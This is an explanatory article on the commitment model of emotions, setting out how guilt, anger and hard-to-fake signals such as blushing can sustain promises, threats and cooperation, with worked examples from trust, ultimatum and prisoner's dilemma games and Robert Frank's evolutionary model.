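# Emotions and Hard-to-Fake Signals as Commitment Devices for Cooperation

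## Promises and threats that do not pay to keep

In economics and evolutionary psychology, the commitment model of the emotions is the proposal that feelings such as guilt and anger bind people to promises and threats that it would be against their interest to carry out. Two economists put it forward in 1987, Jack Hirshleifer in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* and Robert Frank in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. According to the model, other people can partly see who has such feelings. They trust someone who would feel wretched about cheating, and they hesitate to shortchange someone with a temper. What that person gains from their trust and caution may exceed what he loses when he acts on his guilt or anger.

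In game theory, a promise commits the speaker to cooperate when acting selfishly would benefit him more. A threat commits him to harm somebody who does not meet his terms, even if doing so also hurts him. Neither is worth much as a bare statement, as Reed and DeScioli explain in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017), because the speaker can later go back on his word. He needs a commitment device, which is anything that makes a person or system carry out an action later, when it will be against their interest. In the commitment model, an emotional disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, serves as this device.

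### Three small games

Game theorists usually state the problem of cooperation as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that each earns 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 6 and the other earns 0. Each player then earns 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does (6 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 0). So two selfish players both defect and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 4. A cooperator is someone disposed to cooperate even here, and a defector is someone disposed to take the larger payoff.

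Promises and threats are easier to see when one player moves first. In *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) work through two such games, both small enough to solve by hand. In their trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or sends them all to a trustee. Money sent doubles to 6 euros, and the trustee then returns 0, 2, 4 or 6. We can predict what selfish players will do by backward induction, which means starting at the last decision and working back to the first. A selfish trustee who receives the 6 euros returns nothing. The trustor foresees this and keeps his 3 euros. He ends up with 3 euros and she gets 0, although they would have had 4 and 2 if he had sent the money and she had returned 4.

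In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 4 euros, in whole euros. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts an offer of 1 euro, since refusing would leave her with nothing. She may accept or refuse an offer of 0, because she earns nothing either way. The proposer therefore offers 0 if he expects her to accept it, and 1 if he does not. He has no reason to fear that she will refuse 1 euro, just as nobody has reason to trust a selfish trustee.

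Now suppose that the second player in each game cannot help acting otherwise, and that the first player knows it. If the trustor knows that the trustee will return 4 euros, he sends his 3 because he will get 4 back, and she keeps 2 instead of getting nothing. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything under 2, he offers 2, since trying to keep more would leave him with nothing. When the second player acts, returning the money costs the trustee 4 euros, and rejecting an offer of 1 would cost the responder that euro. The second player benefits because the first player expects this behaviour and chooses accordingly. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such behaviour "rationally irrational".

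Commitment in the trust game raises the players' joint earnings from 3 euros to 6, but in the ultimatum game the total stays at 4, so whatever the responder gains, the proposer loses. Commitment can also win the responder more than an even split. A proposer who knew that the responder would refuse anything below 3 would offer 3, preferring 1 euro to none. In a simple model of evolution where proposers can see commitment, responders with ever higher demands spread. The mechanism therefore supports extortion as readily as fair dealing, and Akdeniz and van Veelen place the mafia boss who punishes underpayment on the same spectrum as people who uphold a norm of sharing.

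### Bets, contracts and burned bridges

The idea of commitment is older than its application to feelings. As del Corral recounts in *Why do people keep their promises?*, it entered game theory with Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding work of game theory, rather than the work itself.

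Schelling reasoned from particular examples, as Myerson (2009) observes, and one of them is the sale of a house. The seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so he has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay at most $16,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes the buyer's claim true, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

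Schelling described threats that a person has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The person still has an incentive to commit to the threat beforehand, because if it succeeds, it never has to be carried out. For promises, his example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract. When no commitment device exists, bargains that both sides want fall through. A kidnapper may wish to release his victim, and the victim may gladly swear to keep silent, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

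Schelling acknowledged that such devices have weaknesses. The buyer must make his bet clear to the seller, or he has given up his freedom for nothing. The seller may pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The two can also bind themselves at the same time. If the buyer signs for $16,000 when the seller has already mailed a letter binding himself to $19,000, there is no sale.

Most of these commitment devices lie outside the person. An army burns the bridge behind it, a legislature limits what its negotiators can concede, or a borrower signs a contract. Schelling also mentioned internal devices in passing. He wrote that a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he no longer minds the harm to himself, and people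 who really are vengeful will find this easiest to do.

### Emotions as the device

Reed and DeScioli say Schelling invented a theory of emotion by accident, and that other scholars took it up only decades later. Hirshleifer let a player's preferences depend on what the other player has just done. He applied this idea to games such as a prisoner's dilemma with a first and a second mover, and Akdeniz and van Veelen apply it to the ultimatum game. In the usual account, the responder has fixed preferences and compares the 1 euro she is offered with the 0 she gets by refusing. In Hirshleifer's account, a mean offer makes her angry enough to prefer that both players get nothing, while a generous offer leaves her calm and willing to accept. Because the proposer's offer determines whether she gets angry, her anger guarantees her threat to reject a mean offer and is more than general ill will.

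Frank observed that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but that where a deal depends on trust, a person can profit greatly if others know he is a blusher. In the trust game, suppose the trustee's guilt at keeping all the money feels as bad to her as losing g euros. Keeping everything is then worth 6 − g euros to her, while returning 4 euros leaves her with 2, so she returns the money if g is greater than 4. Frank built a formal model in which such preferences arise because they benefit the people who have them, and in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) he argued that natural selection had shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage as internal commitment devices. Akdeniz and van Veelen find that his idea has since played a surprisingly small part in the scientific debate on the origins of morality.

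Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, distinguish subjective from objective commitment by where the penalty for backing out comes from. In subjective commitment it comes from within, mainly as painful feeling. In objective commitment the person has done something that makes the outside world impose it. Moving retirement savings into an account with a heavy charge for early withdrawal is an objective commitment, while merely deciding to save is not, since one can change one's mind without an outside penalty.

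They object to calling an emotion a commitment "device" at all. They define a device as something a person deliberately uses to make a commitment last, and they argue that saying people use their own guilt this way splits each person into a strategist and a creature with feelings whom the strategist manages. The objection is fair against loose talk of people choosing their emotions. It is weaker against the evolutionary version, in which people did not choose guilt, but those who happened to feel it did better among others who could see it. Under the wide definition of a device, which covers anything that makes a person carry out the later act, guilt qualifies regardless of how it arose.

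Fessler and Quintelier make a more substantial claim, that objective commitments produce more reliable signals. This is plausible, because a lender can read a contract but can't directly observe a borrower's conscience. Inner commitments have compensating strengths, though. The other party to the house buyer's bet might release the buyer for a modest sum, but no third party can release a trustee from her guilt. She can also feel guilty about dealings too small or too private for any court, though she may still talk herself out of it.

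### Two ways of profiting from it

A commitment that others know about can benefit the person who makes it by changing what a given partner does, as in both euro examples, where the players could not choose whom they faced. It can also help that person get a partner. If a trustor can choose between a trustee who is sure to return 4 and one who is sure to keep everything, the trustor picks the first, and the second earns nothing.

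Akdeniz and van Veelen use another game to connect this second route with friendship. Each of two players draws either good luck, worth 3, or bad luck, worth 0. When their luck differs, the lucky player can help the other, which leaves both with 2. The lucky player loses 1 by helping and gets nothing in return. Before the draw, though, neither player knows who will be lucky. When their luck differs, each player averages 1.5 if neither ever helps and 2 if both always do. People who would help therefore do well if they can find one another. This could explain why people care so much whether affection is sincere, since a friend who helps only when it benefits him provides no insurance against bad luck.

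Partner choice does not help hot-tempered people. A proposer who can choose among responders will look for one who accepts low offers, so a responder who would reject them gets no deal. Guilt can help a person whether or not people can choose their partners, but anger helps mainly against those who cannot easily deal with someone else, such as a landlord's sitting tenant or the other driver on a narrow road.

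### Why repetition, kinship and reputation do not cover the same ground

Most theories of how cooperation evolved do not rely on commitment. If the same two people will meet again, someone who cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, so keeping a promise becomes the selfish thing to do. Helping a relative can spread the helper's own genes, and biologists expect such help to evolve where relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the helper's loss. Commitment can work without a second meeting or shared genes. Acting on a commitment is still a loss to the person who does it, but the other party's earlier behavior has already compensated them.

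Those who explain cooperation by repeated interaction can answer that honest conduct between strangers is a leftover habit. If people in the past nearly always dealt with each other again, it may never have been worth distinguishing the rare single encounter. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this. Defecting at the first meeting and cooperating only if there was a second would have been less risky. Experimental subjects also distinguish fairly accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not. Even among people who see each other daily, chances to rescue or betray someone may be so rare that the prospect of retaliation has little effect. These are good reasons to doubt that such honesty is a leftover habit, but they do not rule it out, since nobody has established how common single encounters were.

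Kinship does not easily explain generosity towards strangers, and it explains behaviour in the ultimatum game even less well. A responder who refuses 1 euro makes both players poorer and helps no relative. Fixed goodwill towards others might explain why trustees send money back, and fixed spite might explain why responders refuse it, but the same person cannot have both. Preferences that depend on what the first mover did, as in Hirshleifer's account, can produce both behaviours in one person.

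Reputation is harder to classify because it can both commit people to a course of action and inform others about them. A union that backs down in one wage dispute invites tougher treatment in the next, so it holds firm to protect its position in later bargaining. Schelling counted pledging one's reputation among the most potent means of commitment, and because other people impose the penalty for backing down, it is an external form of commitment. But strangers can also use a person's past conduct simply to judge what sort of person they face. When tough responders prosper in their simulations, some modellers attribute this to reputation. Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to say that reputation provides the information that commitment needs to work.

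### The three conditions

Someone could accept all the benefits of commitment and still doubt that anyone can commit. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this a perfectly valid point but set it aside for the time being, because people in experiments do reject low offers and return money, so the ability to commit seems to have evolved somehow. Whether a particular feeling or signal works as the model requires depends on three conditions.

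1. **The disposition binds.** When the time comes, it makes its owner carry out the promised or threatened act although another act would then pay better, and no later reward makes up the difference. A trustee who returns 4 euros because she hopes for another round tomorrow does not meet this condition.
2. **It is visible to others.** Before they make their own choice, they can tell better than by guessing who has the disposition. They need not always be right. But a responder whose resolve nobody can see gets the same offers as everyone else, and loses money each time she turns one down.
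3. **It is hard to fake.** Showing the signal costs more, or is less feasible, for people who lack the disposition.

How many people can fake a signal before others stop acting on it depends on the stakes, so the limit differs between the two euro games. Suppose that a share q of the trustees who look honest return 4 euros, while the rest keep everything. The trustor gets 4q euros on average if he sends the money and has 3 if he keeps it, so he sends it only if q is above three quarters. Now suppose that a share p of the responders who look fierce refuse anything under 2 euros, while the rest would accept 1. The proposer keeps 2 euros if he offers 2, and 3(1 − p) on average if he offers 1, so he offers 2 once p is above one third.

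With these payoffs, threats keep working with a much larger share of fakers than promises do. The temptation to fake also differs. A responder who looks fierce but would settle for 1 euro earns the same 2 euros as a truly fierce one, as long as proposers give way. A trustee who fakes honesty earns 6 euros, while an honest one earns 2. Once more than a quarter of the honest-looking trustees are fakes, the trustor keeps his money and the honest trustees get nothing either.

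## Robert Frank's model of a visible conscience

In the preface to *Passions within Reason* (1988), Frank recalls that he first sketched his idea in the winter of 1981, believed in 1984 that it was original, and then learned that it was not. Schelling had outlined it in a short 1978 paper, George Akerlof had published a clearer version in 1983, and Hirshleifer, Amartya Sen and David Gauthier had all written about it by 1985. According to Frank, none of them had dealt with how other people could notice that someone has such a disposition. He claims this part as his own, and his model is mostly about what happens to honest people when others can see their honesty fully, partly or not at all.

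Frank introduces the model with a thought experiment. You come home from a crowded concert and find that you have lost an envelope with your name on it and $1,000 in cash inside. Do you know anybody outside your family who would certainly return the money if he found it? Most people can name someone. Yet they have hardly any evidence for their choice, because if this person had kept a lost envelope before, nobody would have found out. They trust him because they believe he would feel terrible about keeping the money.

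Frank cautions that a confident answer shows only that the reader already accepts the model's main premise, since many people who seemed trustworthy have let their friends down in just such a situation. He also expects the answer to depend on the sum. Most people think they know far more people who would return $100 than $1,000, and someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might still keep $50,000.

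### Guilt as a tax on cheating

The sum matters because feelings, as Frank describes them, push people towards an act without forcing it. A dieter can refuse food but stays hungry, and someone who has been wronged can let it pass but stays resentful. Frank compares such feelings to a tax on acting otherwise. Guilt makes cheating less attractive, but a large enough gain will outweigh it.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player gains 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If guilt over defecting feels as bad as losing more than 2, the player cooperates. If the payoffs are ten times larger, the guilt has to outweigh 20, so the same person can cooperate when splitting a restaurant bill and defect when dividing an inheritance. The model keeps the stakes fixed so that everyone is clearly either a cooperator or a defector.

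Anger works the same way in the book's opening example. Smith wants to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones. Getting it back through the courts would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, and Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to deter later thefts. If Jones thinks only of money, Smith can safely take the briefcase. If Jones would be angry enough to give up a day's pay to see Smith in jail, and Smith knows this, Smith won't steal it.

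A feeling also comes immediately, while the material consequences of cheating may take a year. Collins (2012) emphasizes this point in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Suppose a man can gain $100 today by cheating but will lose $150 in business next year, and he values next year's money half as much as today's. The future loss counts as $75 to him, so he cheats. If he also feels guilt as bad as losing $30 today, he stays honest.

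Evolution could have made people patient instead of restraining their impatience with guilt. Collins reports Frank's explanation for why it didn't, which is that natural selection modifies existing traits and does not necessarily produce the best design. Impatience may still have been useful in other parts of life. Collins illustrates this with a scenario that he says may not be true, in which early people had few chances of repeated trade and so lost little later by cheating. When such chances became common, those with some check on their impatience did better.

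In both the $100 example and this story, guilt makes a person do what is good for him in the long run. That is closer to self-control than to commitment, and a patient egoist would behave the same way without guilt. Frank's model concerns the harder case, in which cheating leads to no later loss. Partners meet once, nobody hears afterwards what they did, and only guilt keeps a cooperator from taking the extra 2.

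### When the two types look alike

Imagine a large population of cooperators and defectors. Those who earn more have more children, or more imitators, so their type becomes more common. Call the share of cooperators h. Suppose that the two types look exactly alike and that people pair up at random.

A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability h and earns 4. Otherwise he meets a defector and earns nothing, so his average is 4h. A defector earns 6 from a cooperator and 2 from another defector, which averages 6h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 4h. Defectors therefore always average 2 more than cooperators. When half the population cooperates, for example, cooperators average 2 and defectors 4. The share of cooperators shrinks until none remain, and each defector then earns 2, half of what each person would earn if everyone cooperated.

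A conscience that others cannot detect, then, only costs its owner money. Binmore (2006), who defends Thomas Hobbes's view that rational self-interest largely explains cooperation, rejects the claim that people reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. He traces this claim through Frank's book and Gauthier's work, and counts it among the arguments he thought had finally been dismissed. If he is right, honesty between strangers needs some other explanation, such as the habits of repeated dealing discussed in the previous section.

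### When anyone can see the difference

Now suppose every defector is born with a letter D on his forehead. This image comes from *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument on the teaching site Living Economics. Cooperators deal only with one another and earn 4 each, while defectors are left to deal with each other and earn 2. Cooperators now become more common until the defectors die out.

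In the trust game, visibility helps because a trustee's known honesty persuades the trustor to send his money. But in the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at the same moment, and a selfish player earns 2 more by defecting even against someone he knows to be honest. The letter on the forehead protects cooperators there only because they can refuse a partner. If someone else assigned the pairs, defectors would still collect 6 from every cooperator they met, despite the letters.

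A cooperator could avoid this problem if his conscience troubled him only about cheating other cooperators, because he could then defect when paired with a D. He would average 4h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 2h, while defectors earned 2, so he would come out ahead even in assigned pairs. This fits Akdeniz and van Veelen's view that commitment can work through partner choice but does not require it. However, it requires a conscience that responds to whom he is cheating, not one that simply makes cheating feel bad.

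### When finding out costs something

Real populations contain both honest and dishonest people, and neither of these two cases produces that mixture. Frank gets it by assuming that scrutiny takes time or trouble, which lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1. A cooperator who finds out who is honest and pairs with another cooperator gets 4 − 1 = 3 for certain. If he trusts whoever comes along, he averages 4h. The two are equal when h is 0.75, so scrutiny is worthwhile only when cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population.

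If 90 per cent of people are cooperators, a cooperator who trusts everyone averages 3.6. That is more than the 3 they would net by checking partners first, so no cooperator checks. Defectors then meet cooperators nine times out of ten and average 5.6, so they become more common. If only 60 per cent are cooperators, trusting everyone would bring an average of 2.4, so all cooperators check and net 3. Defectors can then deal only with each other, so they get 2 and become less common. In both cases, the population returns to 75 per cent cooperators.

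Frank argues that where nobody cheats, nobody gains by being careful, so people become careless and cheating becomes profitable. Collins describes the opposite extreme, in which nearly everyone cheats and the few honest people work hard to find each other because they gain so much from cooperating.

When cooperators make up 75 per cent of the population, a cooperator earns 3 whether he checks or not, but a defector earns 2 when cooperators are checking and 5 when they are not. The two types do equally well only if cooperators sometimes don't check. If they all check in two periods out of three, a defector earns 2, 2 and 5, an average of 3. So at the point where the population settles, honest people earn no more than cheats. Both earn 1 less than they would in a population of cooperators who trusted each other, because checking takes effort and people incur losses when they don't check.

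The share of defectors depends on how much it costs to find them. If scrutiny costs s, a careful cooperator earns 4 − s, and the share of cooperators, h, settles at 1 − s/4. Defectors make up 12.5 per cent of the population when s is 0.5 and 37.5 per cent when s is 1.5. Once s exceeds 2, careful cooperators earn less than defectors do among themselves, and cooperators die out, as they do when the types look alike.

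All of this rests on the generous assumption that a single payment of 1 gets a cooperator an honest partner, however rare such partners are. If he instead pays 1 for each person he examines, and candidates turn up in proportion to their numbers, he has to examine 1/h of them on average before he finds a cooperator. He then earns 4 − 1/h on average. Trusting everyone would earn him 4h, which is the same amount when h is one half and more at every other value of h. Scrutiny therefore gives cooperators no advantage over trusting everyone, and the defectors win.

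When each examination reduces a cooperator's payoff by 0.5, cooperators do better by examining potential partners than by trusting them blindly if the share of cooperators is between about 15 and 85 per cent. Below 25 per cent, however, cooperators who examine partners earn less than the 2 that defectors earn among themselves. A population that starts above 25 per cent therefore settles into a stable mixture with about 85 per cent cooperators, while one that starts below 25 per cent loses all its cooperators.

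### Signals that are sometimes wrong

So far we have assumed that scrutiny always gives the right answer. Frank does not think people can read character that well. He cites Neville Chamberlain, who wrote to his sister after meeting Hitler in September 1938 that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but had the impression of a man who would keep his word. Frank claims only that people judge character better than they would by guessing, and that this can be enough. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain helps somebody plan a day outdoors, even though it does not tell him whether it will rain.

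The noisy version of the model gives each person a signal with a certain strength, s, which might combine things such as tone of voice and steadiness of gaze. Cooperators have stronger signals on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some honest people look shifty and some cheats look sincere. A possible partner sees the signal and knows roughly how common cooperators are. From these two facts he can work out the probability that this person is honest, using Bayes's rule:

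P(s) = h·f_C(s) / [h·f_C(s) + (1 − h)·f_D(s)]

Here f_C(s) is how common a signal of that strength is among cooperators, and f_D(s) is how common it is among defectors.

If a certain face is three times as common among cooperators as among defectors, the probability that someone with that face is honest depends on how many people in the population are cooperators. It is 0.9 where 75 per cent are, 0.5 where 25 per cent are, and 0.25 where 10 per cent are. A cooperator who deals with this person can expect to earn 3.6, 2 or 1 respectively. If he could earn 2 by working alone, he would accept the deal in the first population, be indifferent in the second and refuse in the third. An honest person can therefore lose a deal because too few people around him are honest, even if his own conduct and appearance stay the same.

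This also keeps both cooperators and defectors in the population without anyone spending resources on scrutiny. When most people are honest, a cooperator can reasonably accept everyone except those who look least honest, so many defectors find partners and earn more than cooperators do. As defectors multiply, cooperators become choosier. Then only people with very strong signals of honesty find partners, and few defectors have such signals.

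### Whether a few cooperators can get started

A stable mixture explains how honesty lasts but not how it began. In 1989, Joseph Harrington, in a comment on Frank's paper, and Frank, in a published reply, debated whether a few cooperators could invade a population of defectors.

When scrutiny carries a single charge of 1, cooperators can spread even if they are very rare, because two who find each other among thousands of defectors earn 3 each while everyone else earns 2. When each examination carries its own charge, the total charge for finding a partner grows without limit as cooperators become rarer, so even a tiny charge per examination sets a minimum share below which they die out.

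The noisy version gives a less clear answer, which depends on how convincing the best signals are. If one person in a hundred is a cooperator, a stranger is more likely to be a cooperator than a defector only if his signal is over 99 times as common among cooperators as among defectors. Suppose the signal is a blush, and 80 per cent of cooperators blush when they lie but only 20 per cent of defectors do. People known to blush when they lie are then four times as common among cooperators, far below the 99 times required. Until cooperators make up more than a fifth of the population, nobody has reason to trust a blusher, and being one brings no advantage.

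Signals that vary by degree can do better. Suppose signal strength follows a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, and the averages lie two standard deviations apart. When one person in a hundred is a cooperator, about one cooperator in ten has a signal strong enough to be trusted, compared with only about one defector in 2,000. If the people with such signals deal only with each other, and everyone else works alone and earns 2, cooperators average about 2.07 and defectors barely more than 2. The share of cooperators then grows, though slowly. But only about one person in 700 has such a signal, and the calculation assumes these people find one another at no cost.

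Cooperators therefore have a good chance of invading if they already live near each other, but a poor one if they are scattered. This qualifies Akdeniz and van Veelen's claim that commitment needs no population structure (a tendency for similar individuals to meet). The claim holds in their trust game, where the first honest trustee profits at once because even a selfish trustor will send her money. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first cooperator has no other cooperator to profit from. If conscience evolved by Frank's route, it may have started in dealings where one person moves first and only later spread to dealings where both have to be honest.

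### What the model predicts

The model's most distinctive prediction is that cheats persist as a stable minority. The summary on Living Economics adds that this minority should be larger where detecting character takes more effort. With the payoffs used here, it stays below half wherever honesty survives, because cooperators start scrutinizing partners before cheats reach that share. In a purely selfish population, everybody would cheat a stranger whenever it was safe, but Frank maintains that most people do not.

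People should also be warier where cheats are common, and where a cheat can do them more harm. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes the second point to Frank, as a claim about how far evolution develops the ability to read others. It also follows from the payoffs. If a cooperator who meets a defector loses 4 instead of earning nothing, trusting everyone brings 8h − 4, and scrutiny remains worthwhile until 87.5 per cent of people are cooperators. Cheats are rarer when they do more harm, because people go on checking for longer.

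The same work suggests that investment in deceiving others should grow with the gains from cheating. In Frank's model, if a lone defector earned 10 instead of 6, the population would still settle at 75 per cent cooperators, since that share depends only on what cooperators earn. But cooperators would have to check more often, in five periods out of six instead of two out of three, to hold a defector's average down to 3. A society with larger gains from cheating could therefore have no more cheats than another and still put much more effort into detecting them.

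When the population settles, honest people and cheats both earn 3, which is more than the 2 they would earn if everyone cheated. Readers often remember the model as showing that honesty pays, but this is true only in comparison with a population made up entirely of cheats. The model explains how honest people can do as well as successful cheats, and it gives no reason to expect them to earn more.

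Even this is true only on average. An essay on the book in The New York Review of Books (1989) describes three CBS technicians who tried to save a woman from a gunman in Manhattan in 1982 and were all shot dead. A disposition like theirs can still spread if it usually helps the people who have it, just as a strong appetite is useful on the whole even though it sometimes makes people ill.

The same reviewer accuses Frank of switching between two claims: that people care less about material benefit than economists think, and that they obtain it less directly. The complaint is fair to the book's wording, but the model allows both claims, since one is about motives and the other about results. A cooperator returns the envelope because he would feel awful if he kept it. People who feel that way still exist because they earn an average of 3, but if he returned envelopes only to earn that average,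 he would keep the one that nobody could trace to him.

Frank sometimes brings the two closer together. *How Selfish Are People—Really?* (Warsh, 1989) quotes him as saying that he is still annoyed when a plumber asks to be paid in cash, but that he now thinks of his own tax compliance as an investment in maintaining an honest predisposition. This makes more sense if training partly shapes dispositions, as Frank believes, because otherwise it would be odd for a man with a conscience to need such an investment. In his account, nature supplies the link between feeling and body, and culture determines much of what people feel guilty about. The model works whether dispositions are innate or trained, as long as people who have the feeling look different from those who do not.

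Collins doubts that honest people and cheats look different enough. He thinks that faking an emotion is easy, and notes that many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Perhaps cheats stay rare because they are eventually caught and word gets around, in which case reputation protects honest people and faces matter much less. Everyday life offers little help in deciding between these explanations, because most people deal with others whose history they know or can ask about. But Frank's model requires that strangers who meet once and have heard nothing about each other can tell who will cheat better than by chance, whereas reputation gives them no way to tell.

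## What stops a defector from faking the signal

In Frank's model, cooperators do well because others can recognize them. Anyone who looked like a cooperator but cheated would do even better. Suppose that every cooperator blushes when he lies and that people deal only with known blushers, so cooperators earn 4 each. A mutant who blushes just as readily but has no qualms about cheating would earn 6 from every cooperator he meets. If his children inherit both traits, mutants like him will become more common.

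Cooperators and defectors who fake a blush now look alike, so fakes average 2 more than cooperators however common fakes become. Once more than half of the blushers are fakes, cooperators average less than the 2 they could earn alone, so they no longer have a reason to trust a blush.

Biologists know a version of this problem. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that would give its carriers a visible feature, the ability to notice that feature in others, and a tendency to help whoever had it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the feature, which gave the idea its name. Green-bearded helpers prosper by helping one another until individuals appear who have the beard but don't help.

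Frank's 1987 model keeps the signal informative by leaving out cheats who have honest people's signals. It includes only two of the four possible combinations of conduct and signal: honest people with honest people's signals, and cheats with cheats' signals. In the noisy version, some cheats look honest by chance, but their descendants don't inherit the look. If they did, the most honest-looking cheats would leave the most descendants, and cheats would eventually look like everyone else. If 75 per cent of people were honest, a face that once indicated honesty with probability 0.9 would then indicate it with probability 0.75, the same as for a person chosen at random.

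### Why expense alone does not help

A signal can be unreliable even if sending it takes a lot of resources, because a defector gains more from being trusted than a cooperator does. Someone whom nobody trusts earns 2. Being trusted raises a cooperator's payoff to 4 and a defector's to 6, a gain of 2 for the cooperator and 4 for the defector.

Suppose sending the signal lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount. If that amount is 1, both types send it, and if it is 5, neither does. If it is 3, a cooperator who sent the signal would end up with 1, less than he gets without it, while a defector would end up with 3. Only defectors would send it, so a sensible partner would treat it as a warning. As the amount rises, cooperators stop sending the signal before defectors do, because they have less to gain from it.

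A signal therefore separates the two types only if it costs the cooperator less than 2 and the defector more than 4. The cooperator's cost can be zero, since only lying has to be costly. For example, a deposit that its owner forfeits if he cheats costs an honest person nothing, because he gets it back. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed examples in which honest signals cost nothing even though the signaller and the receiver have conflicting interests.

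Expensive shop fronts seem to be a counterexample, since they cost honest and dishonest traders the same and still reassure customers, but this works only because customers talk to each other. Suppose a shop front costs 5 and word gets around after a trader's first fraud. An honest trader gains 2 from each customer and has recovered his money by the third, while a cheat gains 4 from his first customer and then has no others. If customers never talked, the cheat would gain 4 from each one and profit more from the shop front than the honest trader.

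The threshold of 4 applies to a defector who cannot change his ways and would otherwise earn 2. The threshold for fakers to spread through evolution is lower. If cooperators signal for free and earn 4, fakers spread only if they earn more than 4, so faking must cost them less than 2. If it costs 3, a defector who fakes earns 3 instead of 2, but honest people earn 4, so his descendants become a smaller share of the population.

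Whichever threshold applies, faking can become easier. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, object to Frank and Hirshleifer that making the signal harder for defectors favours any mutation that lets a defector produce it as easily as a cooperator does. If faking takes 5 off a defector's payoff today but only 1 off a mutant's, the mutant nets 5 while honest people earn 4. A signal that is hard to fake therefore protects cooperators only if something keeps it hard to fake.

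### Signals that began as something else

Part of Frank's answer in *Passions within Reason* is that signals usually derive from features that first had some other use, a principle he takes from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. The feature must have existed before it became a signal, because the first animal to display it could not have gained from being understood when no other animal knew what the display meant. A large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of its size, and rivals that notice this can avoid a fight they would lose. A small toad cannot croak as deeply, even when sounding larger would help it.

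Frank thinks the outward signs of feeling began as side effects. Guilt and sympathy may first have spread because they helped people resist immediate temptation, and changes in the face, voice and breathing happened to accompany them. Natural selection refined these changes for communication only after others had learned to read them. Because the changes did not arise to persuade anyone, many of them are outside voluntary control.

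This explains well how a signal could start out honest, but it doesn't explain why the signal would stay honest. Once people act on a blush, anyone who can blush at the right moments benefits, and selection begins to act on the blush itself. Frank replies that the machinery behind an emotional expression is complex, so a defector is unlikely to acquire it through a chance mutation. But a defector can inherit that machinery from honest blushers and lose only what made them honest.

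In Frank's theory, guilt causes both the blush and the honest conduct, so a mutation that weakens guilt should weaken both. The mutant would look like a defector and earn 2 instead of 4. A green beard has no such protection if separate genes produce the beard and the helping, because a mutation can disable the helping and leave the beard intact. Evolution also tends to build new functions out of old parts. If the parts of the brain that produce the expression overlap with those that restrain cheating, it is hard to change one without disturbing the other.

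This is an obstacle to faking the signal, but a defector can still get past it, because on Frank's own account a large enough gain outweighs guilt. Cheating gains 2 here, so someone whose guilt feels only as bad as losing 1.5 will blush from real guilt and cheat anyway. He collects the full 6, since his feelings don't reduce his material earnings.

To keep out people who feel guilt but defect anyway, a blush would have to show how strong the guilt is, and observers would have to compare it with what is at stake. A person with guilt worth 1.9 defects and a person with guilt worth 2.1 cooperates, but they presumably look much the same. Observers could insist on a deeper blush, but they would then turn away some honest people. The common cause therefore protects much better against people with no conscience than against those who have one and can live with ignoring it.

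### What a blank face gives away

A defector who cannot fake the signal might try to hide his face instead. Frank answers with what he calls the full-disclosure principle: if some people gain by revealing a trait, others have to reveal it too, because observers will assume the worst about anyone who does not.

Suppose four job applicants have references that rate them 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of 10. If nobody shows a reference, the employer assumes the average, 6, for each. The applicant with the 9 therefore gains by showing hers. The average of the others is now 5, so the applicant with the 7 shows his, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 4. The applicant with the 5 then shows hers. Only the applicant with the 3 has no reason to show his, and the employer can infer his rating from his silence. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps a poker face while others react freely gives observers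 reason to conclude that his reactions would not help him.

The argument addresses concealment but not forgery. It works for the job applicants because their references are genuine. If the weakest applicant could forge a reference rating himself a 9, the employer would learn nothing from the references or from their absence.

Drawing conclusions from a blank face also depends on observers knowing that the person had a signal to show. Suppose again that 80 per cent of cooperators and 20 per cent of defectors blush when they lie, and that 75 per cent of people are cooperators. Someone known not to blush then has about a 43 per cent chance of being a cooperator. A deal with him is worth about 1.7 to a cooperator, who can earn 2 alone, so the cooperator refuses. Refusing people who don't blush keeps out many defectors, but it also excludes the one cooperator in five who doesn't blush.

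### Fakes that are good but not perfect

Frank argues that a signal between parties with conflicting interests must be costly or difficult to fake, but he accepts that some con men manage to fake it. Cooperators need only look different from defectors on average, as in the noisy version of his model.

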